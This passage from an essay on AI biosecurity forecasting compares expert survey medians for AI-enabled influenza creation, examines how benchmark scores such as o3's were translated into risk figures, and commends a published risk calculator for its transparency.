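| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The fivefold increase for the first condition depends on the experts' belief that a high test score indicates practical help. Oddly, the score raised the median more than the practical ability did. The experts may have taken the score as a sign of other abilities too, or the difference may only reflect how hard it is to estimate such small probabilities.

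Most participants expected AI to reach that test score only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. If the experts' answers were a reliable way to convert scores into risk, later forecasts should have been around 1.5%. Yet in the institute's later survey, described in the previous section, the median forecast before participants saw Active Site's results was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of the outbreak. The two surveys had different mixes of participants, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But a government that had used the first survey to convert o3's score into a risk would have got a figure five times as high as the one forecasters gave after the score was known.

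Righetti's estimate is easier to correct than a survey median because he published a calculator with his model. A reader who thinks an attempt rate is ten times too high can lower it and see the new estimate, whereas a reader of a median forecast can't tell which assumption to change.
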